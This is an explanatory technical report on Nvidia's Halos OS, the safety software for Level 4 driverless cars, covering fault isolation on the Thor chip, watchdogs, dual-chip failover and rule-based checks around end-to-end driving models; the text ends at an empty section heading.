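# Nvidia Halos OS: the safety architecture for Level 4 autonomous vehicles

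## Background: driverless cars, end-to-end models and Nvidia's product names

Halos OS is safety software that runs inside driverless cars. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, announced it on March 16, 2026 for vehicles that use DRIVE Hyperion, its reference design of computers and sensors. The software has three layers: an operating system, middleware that links the driving software to the sensors and the rest of the vehicle, and a set of rule-based safety functions such as automatic emergency braking. A neural network does most of the driving, and nobody can read through a neural network and confirm that it will drive safely. So Nvidia surrounds the network with software that engineers can check by older methods.

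Carmakers and ride-hailing companies build on Nvidia's parts; Nvidia does not make cars itself. In the same announcement, Nvidia and Uber said they would run cars with Nvidia's driving software in 28 cities by 2028, starting with Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area by mid-2027.

### Driving without a driver

SAE, the American society of automotive engineers, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 4, the car doesn't need a person to take over, as long as it stays within the conditions its makers designed it for.

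Ksenia Se, who writes for the newsletter Turing Post, rode through San Francisco in a Mercedes-Benz with Nvidia's Level 2 software. When the car tried to enter a packed lane, her guide, Ali Kani of Nvidia's automotive business, thought the driver might have to take over, but the car hesitated and then merged. If it had got stuck, the driver would have taken over. Much of the safety argument for a Level 2 system depends on having that driver, whereas a Level 4 system has to handle such situations itself.

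The difference is greatest after a failure. In its *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report*, Nvidia writes that a Level 2 system must detect the failure and return control to the driver, whereas a Level 3 or Level 4 system must continue to operate safely and reach a minimal risk condition. This is a safe state, such as a stop off the roadway, that the vehicle has to reach by itself. If a computer fails at motorway speed, a Level 2 car sounds an alarm and the driver takes over, but a Level 4 car, which may have nobody in the front seats, still needs enough computing, sensing, steering and braking to get to the shoulder.

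Level 4 cars carry a lot of spare hardware. According to Nvidia's *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, DRIVE Hyperion 10 has two of the company's Thor chips, 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars (laser range sensors) and 12 ultrasonic sensors, so that the car can keep driving if a sensor or computing component fails. Se gives one lidar instead of three, possibly because the specification changed between the two accounts.

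A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for, including roads, weather, speeds and times of day. The ODD makes the Level 4 problem smaller. But according to Nvidia's *What Is A Robotaxi?*, the system must handle every situation it meets within the ODD, including scenarios it wasn't explicitly trained on, and its safety architecture can't rely on human oversight as a layer of protection.

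A car can also find itself outside its ODD without having moved an inch, because the weather turned. Nvidia's example in the safety report is sudden heavy rain that degrades the sensors. There the system hands control to the driver, and comes to a safe stop if it detects significant danger. A car without a driver has only the second option. (The same report calls robotaxis Level 5, which would mean no ODD limits at all. Nvidia's newer material consistently puts them at Level 4.)

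### Separate modules or one network

Until recently, most driving software was a chain of modules. One module turns sensor data into a list of objects and lanes, another predicts where the objects will go, a third plans a path, and the last converts that path into steering and braking. Engineers like this classical stack because they can inspect, test and replace each part. According to Se, its weakness is that the modules discard information early, so the planner receives a cleaned-up scene without the ambiguity of the raw data, and unusual situations that span several modules become hard to handle.

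An end-to-end driving model replaces the chain with one neural network, which engineers train to turn sensor input directly into a planned path. The network doesn't have to reduce the scene to a list of objects partway through, and it can learn driving behavior that nobody wrote down as rules.

End-to-end models are harder to verify than classical stacks. For example, a car must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing. In a classical stack, engineers can split this requirement so that the perception module must report the pedestrian at a given distance and the planner must brake whenever a pedestrian is on the path. They test each module against its own requirement, then argue that if every module passes, the car meets the original requirement. This works because the modules exchange data that people can interpret. A person can compare the list of detected objects with the video and see whether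 a pedestrian is missing.

An end-to-end model need not have such a list. It turns camera data into a path using millions or billions of numbers, and nobody has assigned a requirement to any of them. Engineers can test the whole model, but they cannot build confidence in it piece by piece, and retraining it to fix one scene may change what it does in others. When Nvidia launched Halos in March 2025, Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on autonomous vehicles, said that driving systems developed end to end "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". He was promoting a product and may have overstated the problem, but this is still a considerable concession about a type of model that Nvidia itself promotes.

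Like end-to-end models, classical stacks contain neural networks that nobody can verify line by line. Nvidia's modular software runs more than 20 of them at once, according to the company's safety report. The main difference is that a classical stack has interfaces between modules where engineers can take measurements, which an end-to-end model lacks.

Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of end-to-end models, produces a written reasoning trace along with each path, which could give engineers new points at which to check the model. When Nvidia released a larger version in June 2026, it said that the model provides the interpretability needed for safety validation. Se is less sure, and asks how much of such an explanation is faithful and how much is made up after the fact. That seems the right question, because checking the text doesn't check the path unless the text reflects what produced it.

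Nvidia keeps both kinds of software. A diagram in its product brief (Nvidia, 2025) shows an end-to-end model and a modular stack side by side, with "safety guardrails" that send the vehicle's controls either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

### Broken parts and bad decisions

A car can become dangerous because a chip overheats, a cable comes loose or a program crashes. It can also become dangerous because it makes a wrong decision, even when every part works as intended and diagnostics would find no fault. Se repeats an example from her Nvidia hosts, in which an end-to-end model may plan a right turn on red where this is illegal, because there is a gap in the traffic and the turn is physically possible.

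The car industry has separate international standards for malfunctions and for hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Under the first, ISO 26262, engineers work out what harm a failure could do, set a safety goal to prevent it and give the goal an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The level determines how rigorous the development work has to be, with D the strictest. The second, ISO 21448, covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A camera system that has not malfunctioned but fails to recognise a pedestrian is a SOTIF problem, and so is misuse that the makers could reasonably have foreseen.

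An ASIL D rating for an operating system concerns whether the software underneath the driving model will behave predictably when something goes wrong, not how well the car drives. The typical failures of a neural driving model fall mostly under SOTIF. Spare hardware doesn't prevent SOTIF failures, because two working chips can compute the same bad decision.

To bring the two together, developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The case covers only that use, so one written for dry streets in Madrid does not carry over to Munich in snow.

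### Nvidia's names

Nvidia's naming is a real obstacle to understanding the product, partly because the names overlap and partly because they keep changing.

| Date | Name | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| In use by March 2025 | DRIVE Hyperion | Reference design of computers and sensors for automated vehicles |
| March 2025 | Halos | Umbrella name for Nvidia's vehicle-safety hardware, software, tools and inspection services |
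| January 5, 2026 | Alpamayo | Family of end-to-end driving models, with simulation tools and data |
| March 16, 2026 | Halos OS | The software part of Halos |
| By June 2026 | Safety Evaluation Framework (SEF) | Framework for producing statistical safety evidence |
| October 2026 | Halos SAFE | The name under which Nvidia presented that framework at its GTC conference in Berlin |

The names Halos and Hyperion overlap. The 2025 product brief lists DRIVE Hyperion as an element of Halos. In June 2026, Nvidia described DRIVE Hyperion as a platform that combines computers, sensors and driving software with Halos OS, "the software foundation of Halos". The two descriptions are consistent if "Halos" is a label for everything related to safety and "Halos OS" is the software that ships in the car.

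In a blog post about robotaxi safety, Nvidia divides Halos OS into three in-vehicle layers, called Halos Core (the operating system), Halos SDK (the middleware) and Halos Applications (the rule-based functions), and adds a cloud layer for training and simulation, Halos Infra. Halos Core succeeds an older operating system, DriveOS. Nvidia's descriptions of what Halos OS covers are not fully consistent. *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a more recent Nvidia overview, credits Halos OS with "system software safeguards" and puts the independent checks on the driving model under a separate heading, algorithmic safety.

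People at Nvidia have also used "Halos" much more narrowly. In Se's interview, it meant only the classical safety software that runs beside the end-to-end model. Nvidia now also has a "Halos OS for robotics", with its own Halos Core and Halos Applications. A claim that "Halos" has passed a test or holds a certificate is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which Halos it refers to.

When Nvidia (2026) introduced the Alpamayo family, it said that these models do not run directly in the vehicle. Developers use a large "teacher" model to train a smaller one to imitate it, a process known as distillation, and the smaller model goes into the car. The first Alpamayo had 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Alpamayo 2 Super, from June 2026, has 32 billion. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model for the car itself, followed in October. It has 2 billion parameters and is designed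 to run ten times a second on the Thor chip, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Berlin conference. Se raises the open question of how much of a teacher's behaviour survives distillation. Good results for the large model are therefore only indirect evidence about the small one. Se also cites Nvidia's disclaimer that the open Alpamayo models are not a full driving stack and have not gone through automotive-grade validation.

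By October Nvidia had extended the name again to cover "Alpamayo Stack", the driving software it offers to carmakers. Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that carmakers can instead pair Hyperion with their own code. Nissan is building on Hyperion with software from the British company Wayve, and Uber's planned robotaxis in Munich will use software from Autobrains. The driving model that Halos OS has to contain may therefore come from another company.

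Halos SAFE seems to be an expanded and renamed version of the SEF. Potter and 凤凰网 both reported Halos SAFE as new in October, but Nvidia's blog post had already described the SEF as "recently released" in June. The two have much the same purpose, which is to provide tools and guidelines for building a safety case, from Level 2 driver assistance to Level 4 robotaxis. In its technical brief on the SEF, Nvidia aims for "statistical guarantees" that a system meets its safety goals.

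### Who produced the evidence

Most public knowledge of Halos OS comes from Nvidia's own press releases, blog posts and technical briefs. These show what the company says it has built, and sometimes how, but they are poor evidence of how well it works. Some of the figures measure only effort, and not consistently. In the Halos launch post, Nvidia claims more than 15,000 engineering years invested in vehicle safety, while in its safety report it claims more than 1,500 engineer-years in the "automotive safety process". The two figures may count different things.

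Outside assessors have examined some of the parts. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified version 6.0 of DriveOS under ISO 26262, and its competitor TÜV Rheinland assessed Nvidia's driving software against United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. Both assessments predate Halos OS. The Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab is not an outside check on Nvidia, because Nvidia owns it. The lab inspects how partners' products fit together with Nvidia's, and is accredited by the American accreditation body ANAB. On its web page about Halos, Nvidia quotes certifiers who welcome the lab's reports as an aid to their own work.

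Research papers provide the theory of what a safety monitor can guarantee, and Nvidia counts more than 330 of its own on vehicle safety. Halos SAFE is meant to provide the statistical evidence by combining simulation, tests on real hardware, road trials and fleet monitoring. Nvidia developed its evaluation workflows with the engineering firms dSPACE and IVEX and with TÜV Rheinland, which has also assessed Nvidia's software.

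Road experience is the most limited evidence. Potter noted in October 2026 that none of the European projects on Hyperion was yet running as a full commercial service. Se's ride was at Level 2, with a driver ready to take over, and the car occasionally braked needlessly. Nvidia says that every major robotaxi programme at commercial scale uses its technology, but it counts training and simulation as well as computers in the car. Its list includes Tesla, which trains its driving networks on Nvidia supercomputers, but that isn't evidence about Halos OS.

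## How the operating system and middleware contain faults

Halos Core and Halos SDK, the two lower layers of Halos OS, are meant to stop a fault in one part of the car's computer from spreading to the parts that steer and brake. Nvidia has renamed DriveOS as Halos Core, but its manuals still use the old name, as does the version it released for the Thor chip in August 2026, DriveOS 7.2.5. The DriveOS manuals are therefore the best public account of how Halos Core works, along with Nvidia's documents on the robotics version, which also runs on Thor. Some manual pages describe Orin, the previous chip, so details may differ on Thor.

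### Partitions on one chip

Thor has 14 general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor (GPU) for neural-network arithmetic, and several smaller processors for jobs such as camera control. Software of very different quality can share this hardware. For example, braking software may run next to a data recorder or the dashboard graphics, and a crash in the graphics must not disable braking.

A hypervisor is a layer of software underneath the operating systems. As Nvidia explains in *Virtualization Concepts*, its hypervisor divides the chip into partitions, each holding either an operating system (a "guest") or a single program that runs without one. Each guest can use only the processor time and memory that the hypervisor has given it. When a program in a guest reads or writes an address, the processor's memory hardware translates that address through a table that only the hypervisor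 can change. Other partitions' memory isn't in the table, so the program cannot reach that memory, however it fails.

Devices need a separate barrier because a camera interface or a network card can write to memory without going through the processor. For the robotics version, Nvidia lists memory management units and firewalls on the chip's internal network. Several partitions have to share some hardware, such as the GPU and storage. A small driver in each guest sends requests to a server, which operates the device. This keeps the guests apart, although a fault in the server would presumably affect every guest that depends on it.

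The hypervisor follows a configuration table, which lists the partitions, their memory, the channels between them and the devices each may use. A wrong entry could undo the isolation even if the hypervisor had no bugs. Nvidia's *DriveOS Configuration* says that developers can easily introduce mistakes, and that having so few automatic checks results in "low confidence" in the configurations. For example, a developer may cut the power to a device in one file but forget to unassign it in two others, which makes the software crash while running. Nvidia scheduled a tool to catch such errors for 7.2.6, the release after August's. A carmaker will presumably review its production configuration more thoroughly than this suggests, but the hypervisor's isolation depends on that review.

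### QNX, Linux or both

Nvidia's certified configurations use QNX, a real-time operating system from BlackBerry. QNX has a small kernel (the core of an operating system, which has full access to the machine), and most drivers run outside it as ordinary processes. If a driver crashes, the rest of the system can keep running. Linux, which has much wider support among AI developers, puts most drivers and services inside one large kernel.

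Halos Core can run applications on either QNX or Linux. But Nvidia's product page lists the ASIL D certificate for "QNX safety configurations" of the DriveOS 6.0 foundation, so the certificate should not be taken to cover a car that runs only Linux.

It would make sense to run Linux for the AI software alongside QNX for the safety functions. Nvidia offers this arrangement for robots, and QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics* says Nvidia's hypervisor strictly partitions the two. For cars, the public documents conflict. Nvidia's *Virtualization Concepts* says developers can run QNX or Linux, "but not both". However, in the Nvidia forum thread *Does Drive AGX Thor supports user-programmable R-Cores*, arqam.gadit posted a table in which both run at once, and an Nvidia moderator replied that it looked good.

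The most likely explanation is that carmakers get a different product from the one released to the public. When a developer asked about isolation in the thread *DriveWorks Guest OS / Hypervisor / Qemu*, Nvidia answered that the public release doesn't support safety solutions and runs a single guest operating system. But Nvidia's *FSI and Safety Services Package (FSISSP) Changes*, which covers Thor's safety software up to release 7.2.4, still listed support for several virtual machines, and for restarting one of them, as "Planned".

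A hypervisor protects partitions from each other, but it doesn't protect programs in the same partition from each other. Nvidia promotes the August release partly as a way to run autonomous driving, the instrument cluster and infotainment "within a single VM" (virtual machine). There, the guest operating system and the GPU's scheduler have to keep the programs apart. In its post on robotaxi safety, Nvidia says the hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions "so failures can't reach vehicle controls". That is plausible if those functions have their own partition, but the public documents don't show that they do in a given car.

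### What certified CUDA and TensorRT cover

Unlike most operating systems, Halos OS has to cover the GPU in its safety argument, because the driving model runs there. Halos Core therefore includes safety-certified support for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs, and TensorRT, which turns a trained neural network into an efficient program and runs it.

The certified part of TensorRT is more limited than the ordinary product. In its notes for an older release, Nvidia describes a separate safety runtime that supports only a limited set of operations. Developers build the network on another machine within those limits, and the package includes a consistency checker. A certified runtime should execute the network correctly, so it will also reproduce any mistakes the network has learned.

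Halos Core also contains TensorRT Edge-LLM, an open-source framework for running language models in the car. In its robotaxi post, Nvidia calls CUDA and TensorRT "safety-certified" but calls Edge-LLM only "high-performance". A driving model that reasons in text may therefore depend on software that is not safety-certified.

### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, lets software with different safety ratings share a computer if the developers can show freedom from interference. This means that a failure in one element cannot cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. If the developers can't show this, they have to develop all the software on the computer, including the music player, to the strictest rating that any part needs.

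Interference can happen in memory or in time. If a bug in the recorder overwrites the speed value that the braking function reads, the braking function will compute a wrong answer even though its own code is correct. If the recorder occupies the processor for 200 milliseconds, the braking function may finish its calculation too late. At 100 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time.

Partitions keep many memory faults from spreading. To contain timing faults, designers use schedulers that reserve processor time and watchdogs, which are timers that raise an alarm unless the software checks in regularly. *Foundation Virtualization Stack*, written for an older release, describes a watchdog service that runs in its own privileged partition and has a client in each guest. If a guest freezes, its client stops checking in, and the service can detect this because it runs outside the guest. The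 GPU needs similar safeguards. For the robotics version of Thor, Nvidia lists a watchdog on graphics execution and hardware support for switching between tasks.

### Nvidia's concept for a safer Linux

Nvidia gave its most detailed public explanation of the interference an operating system has to prevent in a talk at the Automotive Linux Summit in December 2025. The talk presented a concept for qualifying Linux up to ASIL B, two levels below the highest (Nvidia, 2025). TÜV SÜD had reviewed the approach but not a finished product. The concept does not describe how the certified QNX configurations of Halos Core work.

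Code in the Linux kernel can write to any kernel address that isn't write-protected, including the data of every driver, the memory and program code of every process, and the controls of hardware devices. A bug in a Wi-Fi driver can therefore corrupt the braking software, even if that software has no faults of its own. The bug can also overwrite the scheduler's records or switch off interrupts (the signals that make the processor respond to hardware), so that the braking software never runs.

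Checking the whole Linux kernel isn't practical. Linux 6.5 has nearly 37 million lines of code, and developers make about nine changes an hour. Nvidia estimated that qualifying just 5 per cent of it by traditional methods, at 1,500 lines per engineer per year, would take 1,226 engineers a year and cost about $300 million. Nvidia therefore proposes to leave most of Linux as it is and protect the safety-related software from it.

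Under the proposal, the kernel gets an additional memory context for each ASIL. Code running in a context can write only to data of the same or a lower level, and the processor's memory management unit enforces this rule. If an ordinary Wi-Fi driver tries to write into the memory of an ASIL B braking process, the hardware blocks the write. Each level has its own memory pool, and a monitor checks that requests draw on the right one. A driver that serves both ordinary and safety-related software switches into the higher context for its safety-related work and must drop that context's access rights when it leaves.

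At startup, the kernel creates the memory pools, then starts the safety-related drivers and processes, and then blocks any further allocation of safety-rated memory. The car may start driving itself only after these steps. From then on, the system treats a forbidden write, an attempt to get more protected memory or a departure from the expected timing as a sign of a fault.

Write protection does not ensure that the scheduler runs on time, so Nvidia adds independent watchdogs for processes, their individual threads, and the kernel's own threads and interrupt handling. The main watchdog uses challenge and response, which requires the monitored software to return a correct answer. A program stuck in a loop might keep resetting a simple timer, but it is much less likely to keep answering correctly.

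All this takes memory and processor time, and developers have to choose between more context switches and more analysis of which code needs them. As presented, the write rule does not limit what code may read, so a safety function can still read a bad value from less trusted software and has to check such inputs itself.

### Processors that watch the main processor

Thor has a functional safety island, a small group of processors on the same chip, because software on the main cores can't reliably report that those cores have failed. In its brief on the robotics version, Nvidia describes redundant processors with their own memory, power rail and clocks. According to arqam.gadit's table, the island's cores run in lockstep, meaning two cores execute the same instructions and the hardware compares the results. Customers using the public kit cannot program the island.

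A second safeguard, the safety microcontroller, is on the circuit board outside the chip. It covers failures that would disable all of Thor, including the safety island.

Nvidia's *Safety Framework and Error Reporting*, written for Orin, explains that hardware faults and some software-detected errors raise an interrupt on the island, which then informs the microcontroller over a serial link and an error pin. On Thor, according to Nvidia's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps*, the microcontroller checks the pin every millisecond and exchanges a packet with the island every 10 milliseconds. The pin keeps toggling in normal operation, so the microcontroller can detect a completely dead chip because the signal gets stuck.

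On Orin, the queue for errors from two types of flash storage holds only one entry, so a serious error may be lost if it arrives while the software is reporting a minor one. To address this documented weakness, Nvidia suggests treating every error from those devices as the most serious kind.

In the robotics brief, Nvidia also claims different safety levels for different kinds of fault. It says its process for developing the chip, which is meant to avoid design mistakes, complies with ISO 26262 up to ASIL D, the strictest level. But it says the chip meets the requirements for catching random hardware failures, where parts break in use, only at ASIL B. Designers can compensate by having different units check each other, such as the GPU and the main processor, or by adding another chip.

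### Halos SDK and its predecessors

Halos Core keeps programs apart, while Halos SDK organises how they exchange data. A robotaxi's cameras, radars and lidars deliver data in different formats and at different rates. Halos SDK's sensor abstraction layer gives them a common interface, so engineers can replace a camera without rewriting the driving software. A vehicle abstraction layer does the same for the connection to the rest of the vehicle. Both layers help with safety mainly by reducing the amount of custom code that could contain mistakes.

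The scheduler controls when each task runs. Nvidia calls it deterministic, meaning that its timing is predictable, not necessarily fast. A task that always takes 40 milliseconds is easier to build a safety argument on than one that usually takes 10 but occasionally takes 200, because engineers can set a deadline and treat every miss as a fault.

Zero-copy communication lets programs pass large data, such as camera images, by sharing a buffer instead of copying it. This saves time but makes isolation harder, because both programs use the same memory. The system needs strict rules about who may write and when, so that the sender cannot alter an image while the receiver is reading it.

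The last two parts are a framework for handling system errors and a recorder that stores driving scenarios. Engineers can use the recordings to find out what input the car received before it behaved unexpectedly, but the recorder doesn't stop faults from spreading.

Much of this existed before Halos OS, in DriveOS or in DriveWorks, Nvidia's older middleware.

| Part of Halos SDK | Older counterpart | Apparent change |
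|---|---|---|
| Sensor abstraction layer | DriveWorks layer of the same name, with recording and replay | Little beyond the packaging |
| Vehicle abstraction layer | DriveWorks module VehicleIO, which sends commands to the vehicle and reads its state | New name, possibly wider scope |
| Deterministic scheduler | System Task Manager, supplied with DriveWorks | Probably a successor or a new name |
| Zero-copy communication | NvStreams in DriveOS | Moved or renamed |
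| System error handling | Health service in DriveWorks and error reporting in DriveOS | Possibly a single framework for both |
| Scenario data recorder | DriveWorks data recorder | Possibly more selective recording |

The third column is inference, because Nvidia hasn't published a mapping from the old parts to the new. The boundary between the layers also isn't settled. Nvidia's Halos Core page lists DriveWorks as part of Halos Core, but the functions Nvidia advertises for Halos SDK are largely those of DriveWorks. Nvidia's *Embedded Software Components* (2026), a contents page from August, still lists DriveWorks under its old name in the DriveOS guide.

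Nvidia has made the middleware smaller. In the forum thread *Drive OS 7 CGF support + Camera support*, Nvidia staff told sushant.bahadure that release 7.0.3 had dropped the Compute Graph Framework, a tool for connecting processing steps. Nvidia wanted DriveWorks to be more mature and easier to use in production, and told developers to call its functions directly. This may help safety more than a new feature would, because a smaller library is easier to verify.

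### Two chips and overlapping sensors

Partitions do not help if the whole chip stops, which it can do by design. Thor's memory corrects single-bit errors and detects, but cannot correct, double-bit errors. According to the integration guide, an uncorrected memory error triggers a hard reset of Thor, and the car needs another computer until the chip has restarted.

DRIVE Hyperion has two Thor chips for this reason, but it's not clear how they divide the work. Poorsartep reports in *NVIDIA Expands Global DRIVE Hyperion Ecosystem* that the two-chip platform performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second, which is the figure Nvidia gives elsewhere for a single Thor. He may have quoted the figure for one chip, or Nvidia may count the second chip as a reserve. If both chips share the full driving load, a car that loses one has to drive with less computing power.

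The sensors overlap as well. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, and lidar measures distance in the dark. In its safety report, Nvidia describes using several different methods for each major function so that one weakness doesn't defeat them all. This diversity matters more than the number of sensors, because fog can impair fourteen cameras at once. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that makes supposedly independent components fail together. A software bug can do the same to two Thor chips that run identical software.

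Public documents describe many of the features needed to switch from one Thor chip to the other. The DriveOS 7.0 feature list from August (Nvidia, 2025) includes data transfer between two Thors, firmware that lets the safety microcontroller manage both, and a way to restore the link between them without rebooting the chip that still works. But the later document on the safety software lists "Support for dual Thor board designs" as planned. Support for two Thors may have been ready on the microcontroller before it was ready on the chips.

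When the safety island reports a critical error, a module on the microcontroller signals an error handler to "initiate a failover". The integration guide does not specify what takes over, how long the switch takes, or whether the second chip runs the full driving model or only enough software to stop safely. Nvidia treats the error handler as part of the application on the microcontroller, so the carmaker presumably decides much of this.

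At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during a half-second takeover, so the second chip probably has to be running already, with a current view of the road. The DriveOS list includes sending camera images from chip to chip. If the second Thor gets its images only through the first, it will lose them when it has to take over. A carmaker could avoid this by wiring cameras to both chips or giving each chip its own cameras.

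### A camera driver hangs at 100 km/h

Suppose the driver software for a front camera hangs while the car is on a motorway. Nvidia pointed out in its Linux talk that a car at 100 km/h covers a metre every 36 milliseconds. At a typical camera rate of 30 pictures a second, the car moves almost a metre between pictures.

The driving software has to detect that camera images have stopped arriving, without getting stuck itself. According to Nvidia's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, calls to the sensor layer either return at once or wait only up to a time limit. The sensor layer has an error code for "no new data", which Nvidia routes through a health service in DriveOS 7. Worse, the hung driver might leave the last image in place, so that the software keeps receiving a sharp, well-formed image of road the car has already passed. DriveOS 7 checks for frozen and delayed frames, which should catch this.

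The effects on the rest of the computer are inferred here. Under QNX, the device driver would probably be a separate process that the system can stop and restart while everything else runs. Under Linux, a driver that hangs inside the kernel may block other software in the same partition, possibly including the driving model. A watchdog should then report the fault, and functions in other partitions should keep running.

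The car's reaction is also inferred. A single failed camera probably wouldn't justify switching chips. It would make more sense for the car to rely on its other sensors, slow down and try to restart the camera's driver software, then pull over if the camera doesn't recover. But if the hang has frozen the driving model, the car would need a fallback plan from elsewhere, perhaps the second Thor.

| Step | Time | Distance at 100 km/h | Basis |
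|---|---|---|---|
| Notice missing pictures | 100 ms | 2.8 m | Nvidia documents the check; the time limit is an assumption |
| Pass a report to the microcontroller | Up to 10 ms, plus processing | 0.3 m or more | Documented packet interval; inferred that this fault would take this route |
| Restart the driver or work around the camera | Unknown | Unknown | Inferred |
| Brake to a stop, if necessary | 4.6 s | 64 m | Inferred; assumes steady braking at 6 m/s² |

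Detection and reporting add only about three metres to a stop that takes 64. An undetected fault is more dangerous. If the frozen picture went unnoticed for two seconds, the car would travel 56 metres using an outdated view from that camera.

If the camera works but the driving model plans the illegal right turn on red described in Se's account, the planned path still reaches the vehicle interface intact and on time. Neither Halos Core nor Halos SDK would report an error, because they check for late, missing or corrupted data, and this plan is none of those.

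## How rule-based checks surround the neural driving model

Halos Applications, the top layer of Halos OS, is meant to catch a bad plan that arrives intact and on time. In its robotaxi post, Nvidia describes the layer as deterministic, rule-based functions that engineers have analysed and designed to stay within defined bounds. It lists "world model perception", which supplies a picture of the surroundings, and active safety functions including automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning, blind spot monitoring and collision warning.

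Deterministic software always gives the same output for the same input. Alpamayo doesn't normally work this way. Nvidia's sample code for Alpamayo 2 Super picks a path at random from the range the model predicts is likely, so two runs on the same scene can produce different paths. Engineers can test a deterministic rule at its limits and rely on getting the same result on the road, though that result may still be wrong.

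### Active safety functions without a driver

The active safety functions come from ordinary driver assistance. Emergency braking stops or slows the car when a collision is imminent. The other three functions Nvidia names mainly warn the driver that the car is drifting out of its lane, that another vehicle is in the blind spot, or that the car is closing on something too fast. A robotaxi has no driver to warn, but its software could still use the signals, for example to delay a lane change while a vehicle is in the blind spot. Nvidia hasn't explained what happens to these signals at Level 4.

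When Nvidia launched Halos OS, it presented this active safety stack as the guardrails for reasoning-based AI. It cited the stack's five-star safety rating, which comes from tests of driver assistance.

Emergency braking usually acts late. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 12 metres to stop, so braking can wait until less than a second before the car would hit a stationary obstacle. Waiting avoids many false alarms, because a collision is rarely in doubt by then. But emergency braking does not prevent an illegal right turn on red if nobody is in the way. To prevent that turn, software has to check the path before the car follows it.

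### Rules that depend on neural networks

A rule can only act on objects in its input. According to its safety report, Nvidia builds the "World Model" with a combination of deep learning and traditional signal processing. The perception software looks for obstacles, drivable space, lane edges, traffic lights, stop signs and stop lines. A planning module then finds and scores a set of possible paths. Kani told Chen, in *Q&A with NVIDIA*, that world models typically use bird's-eye-view transformers, which are neural networks that combine sensor data into a map seen from above. (Nvidia also uses "world model" for Cosmos, which generates artificial driving scenes for training and testing. That is a different thing.)

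Halos Applications applies its rules only after neural networks in the perception software have interpreted the scene. The rule "do not cross the stop line while the light is red" takes a few lines of code, which engineers can verify. But the rule relies on the perception software to detect the red light. If the neural networks miss it, even a correctly written rule will let the car through.

This is still easier to check than an end-to-end model, because engineers can measure how often the perception software misses a red light, and at what distance. Nvidia's software also tracks objects over several frames and combines different sensors, so one bad camera image won't necessarily remove a cyclist from the world model. On a product page, Nvidia calls the perception and planning stack "safety-certified", but a certificate for software development does not show how often the software detects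 objects.

Nvidia's figures for safety monitors can add to the confusion. The product brief cites more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors", and Kani told Chen there were tens of thousands. He compared them to the error-correcting codes in computer memory. Such monitors may detect a corrupted number, but they won't detect that the car is making a bad turn.

### Two plans and a choice

The diagram in Nvidia's 2025 product brief shows how the plan check fits in. The brief doesn't explain the diagram in words, so the order of the steps is partly inferred here.

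Both the end-to-end model and the modular stack receive sensor data and navigation instructions. The end-to-end model outputs a path, and the modular stack produces another through perception, prediction and planning. Two more boxes, which Nvidia labels "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails", appear to feed into the choice between the paths. The control software then receives either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" and turns it into steering and braking.

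An anomaly is something unusual in the scene or the data, such as a sofa on the motorway. In its safety report, Nvidia says it is exploring networks that predict how a scene will develop, so that the car can distinguish anomalies that require fail-safe behaviour from those it can ignore. Uncertainty could be measured in several ways, such as by sampling several paths from the driving model and seeing how far they diverge, but Nvidia hasn't said which method it uses. Signals like these are statistical and probably learned, so they need to be tested differently from the rules.

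Nvidia's own driving software, DRIVE AV, has the same basic design, which the company calls "dual-stack". According to Nvidia's announcement of the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, the end-to-end model does the core driving while a classical safety stack "built on" Halos runs in parallel. The classical stack adds redundancy in sensing, planning and execution, Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety as Mercedes-Benz CLA*. eeNews Europe reports a similar arrangement for the planned Level 4 version of the Mercedes S-Class. During a test drive described in TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company keeps the classical stack because "we don't know what it can't do", referring to Alpamayo.

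People at Nvidia have given three different accounts of how the car chooses a plan:

| Account | Rule it suggests | Effect on a confident but dangerous plan |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, at the CES trade show in January 2026 | Return to the simpler stack when confidence is low | Accepts it |
| Sarah Tariq, who leads Nvidia's driving software | Pick the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's | Depends on how the software scores safety and comfort |
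| Xinzhou Wu, Nvidia's head of automotive | Check every end-to-end path with the classical stack | Rejects it if the stack detects the danger |

Huang's account comes from TechInformed (2026), Tariq's from RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), and Wu's from The Verge's *Even Nvidia’s head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). The third column is inferred. The three executives may be describing parts of one system, which could reject unsafe paths, switch stacks when uncertainty is high, and score the remaining paths. Wu's account is the most detailed and fits the word "validated" in the diagram.

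Wu also told The Verge that the software compares the paths from the two stacks at every frame. The paths can differ without either being wrong, since one careful driver might wait behind a double-parked van while another goes round it. The software therefore needs a safety test beyond checking whether the paths match, or it would reject much of the natural driving that Nvidia wants from the end-to-end model.

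Timing is another difficulty because the classical stack that does the checking is slower than the model it checks. Wu said that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to get from sensor input to path, while the end-to-end model takes less than 100. At 50 km/h, a car travels about four metres in 300 milliseconds. Waiting for a full pass through the classical stack at each check would remove the end-to-end model's speed advantage, so the software probably checks each new path against the latest finished world model and estimates where objects have moved since. This check would be fast, but it would rely on a slightly old view of the road.

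### How independent the checks are

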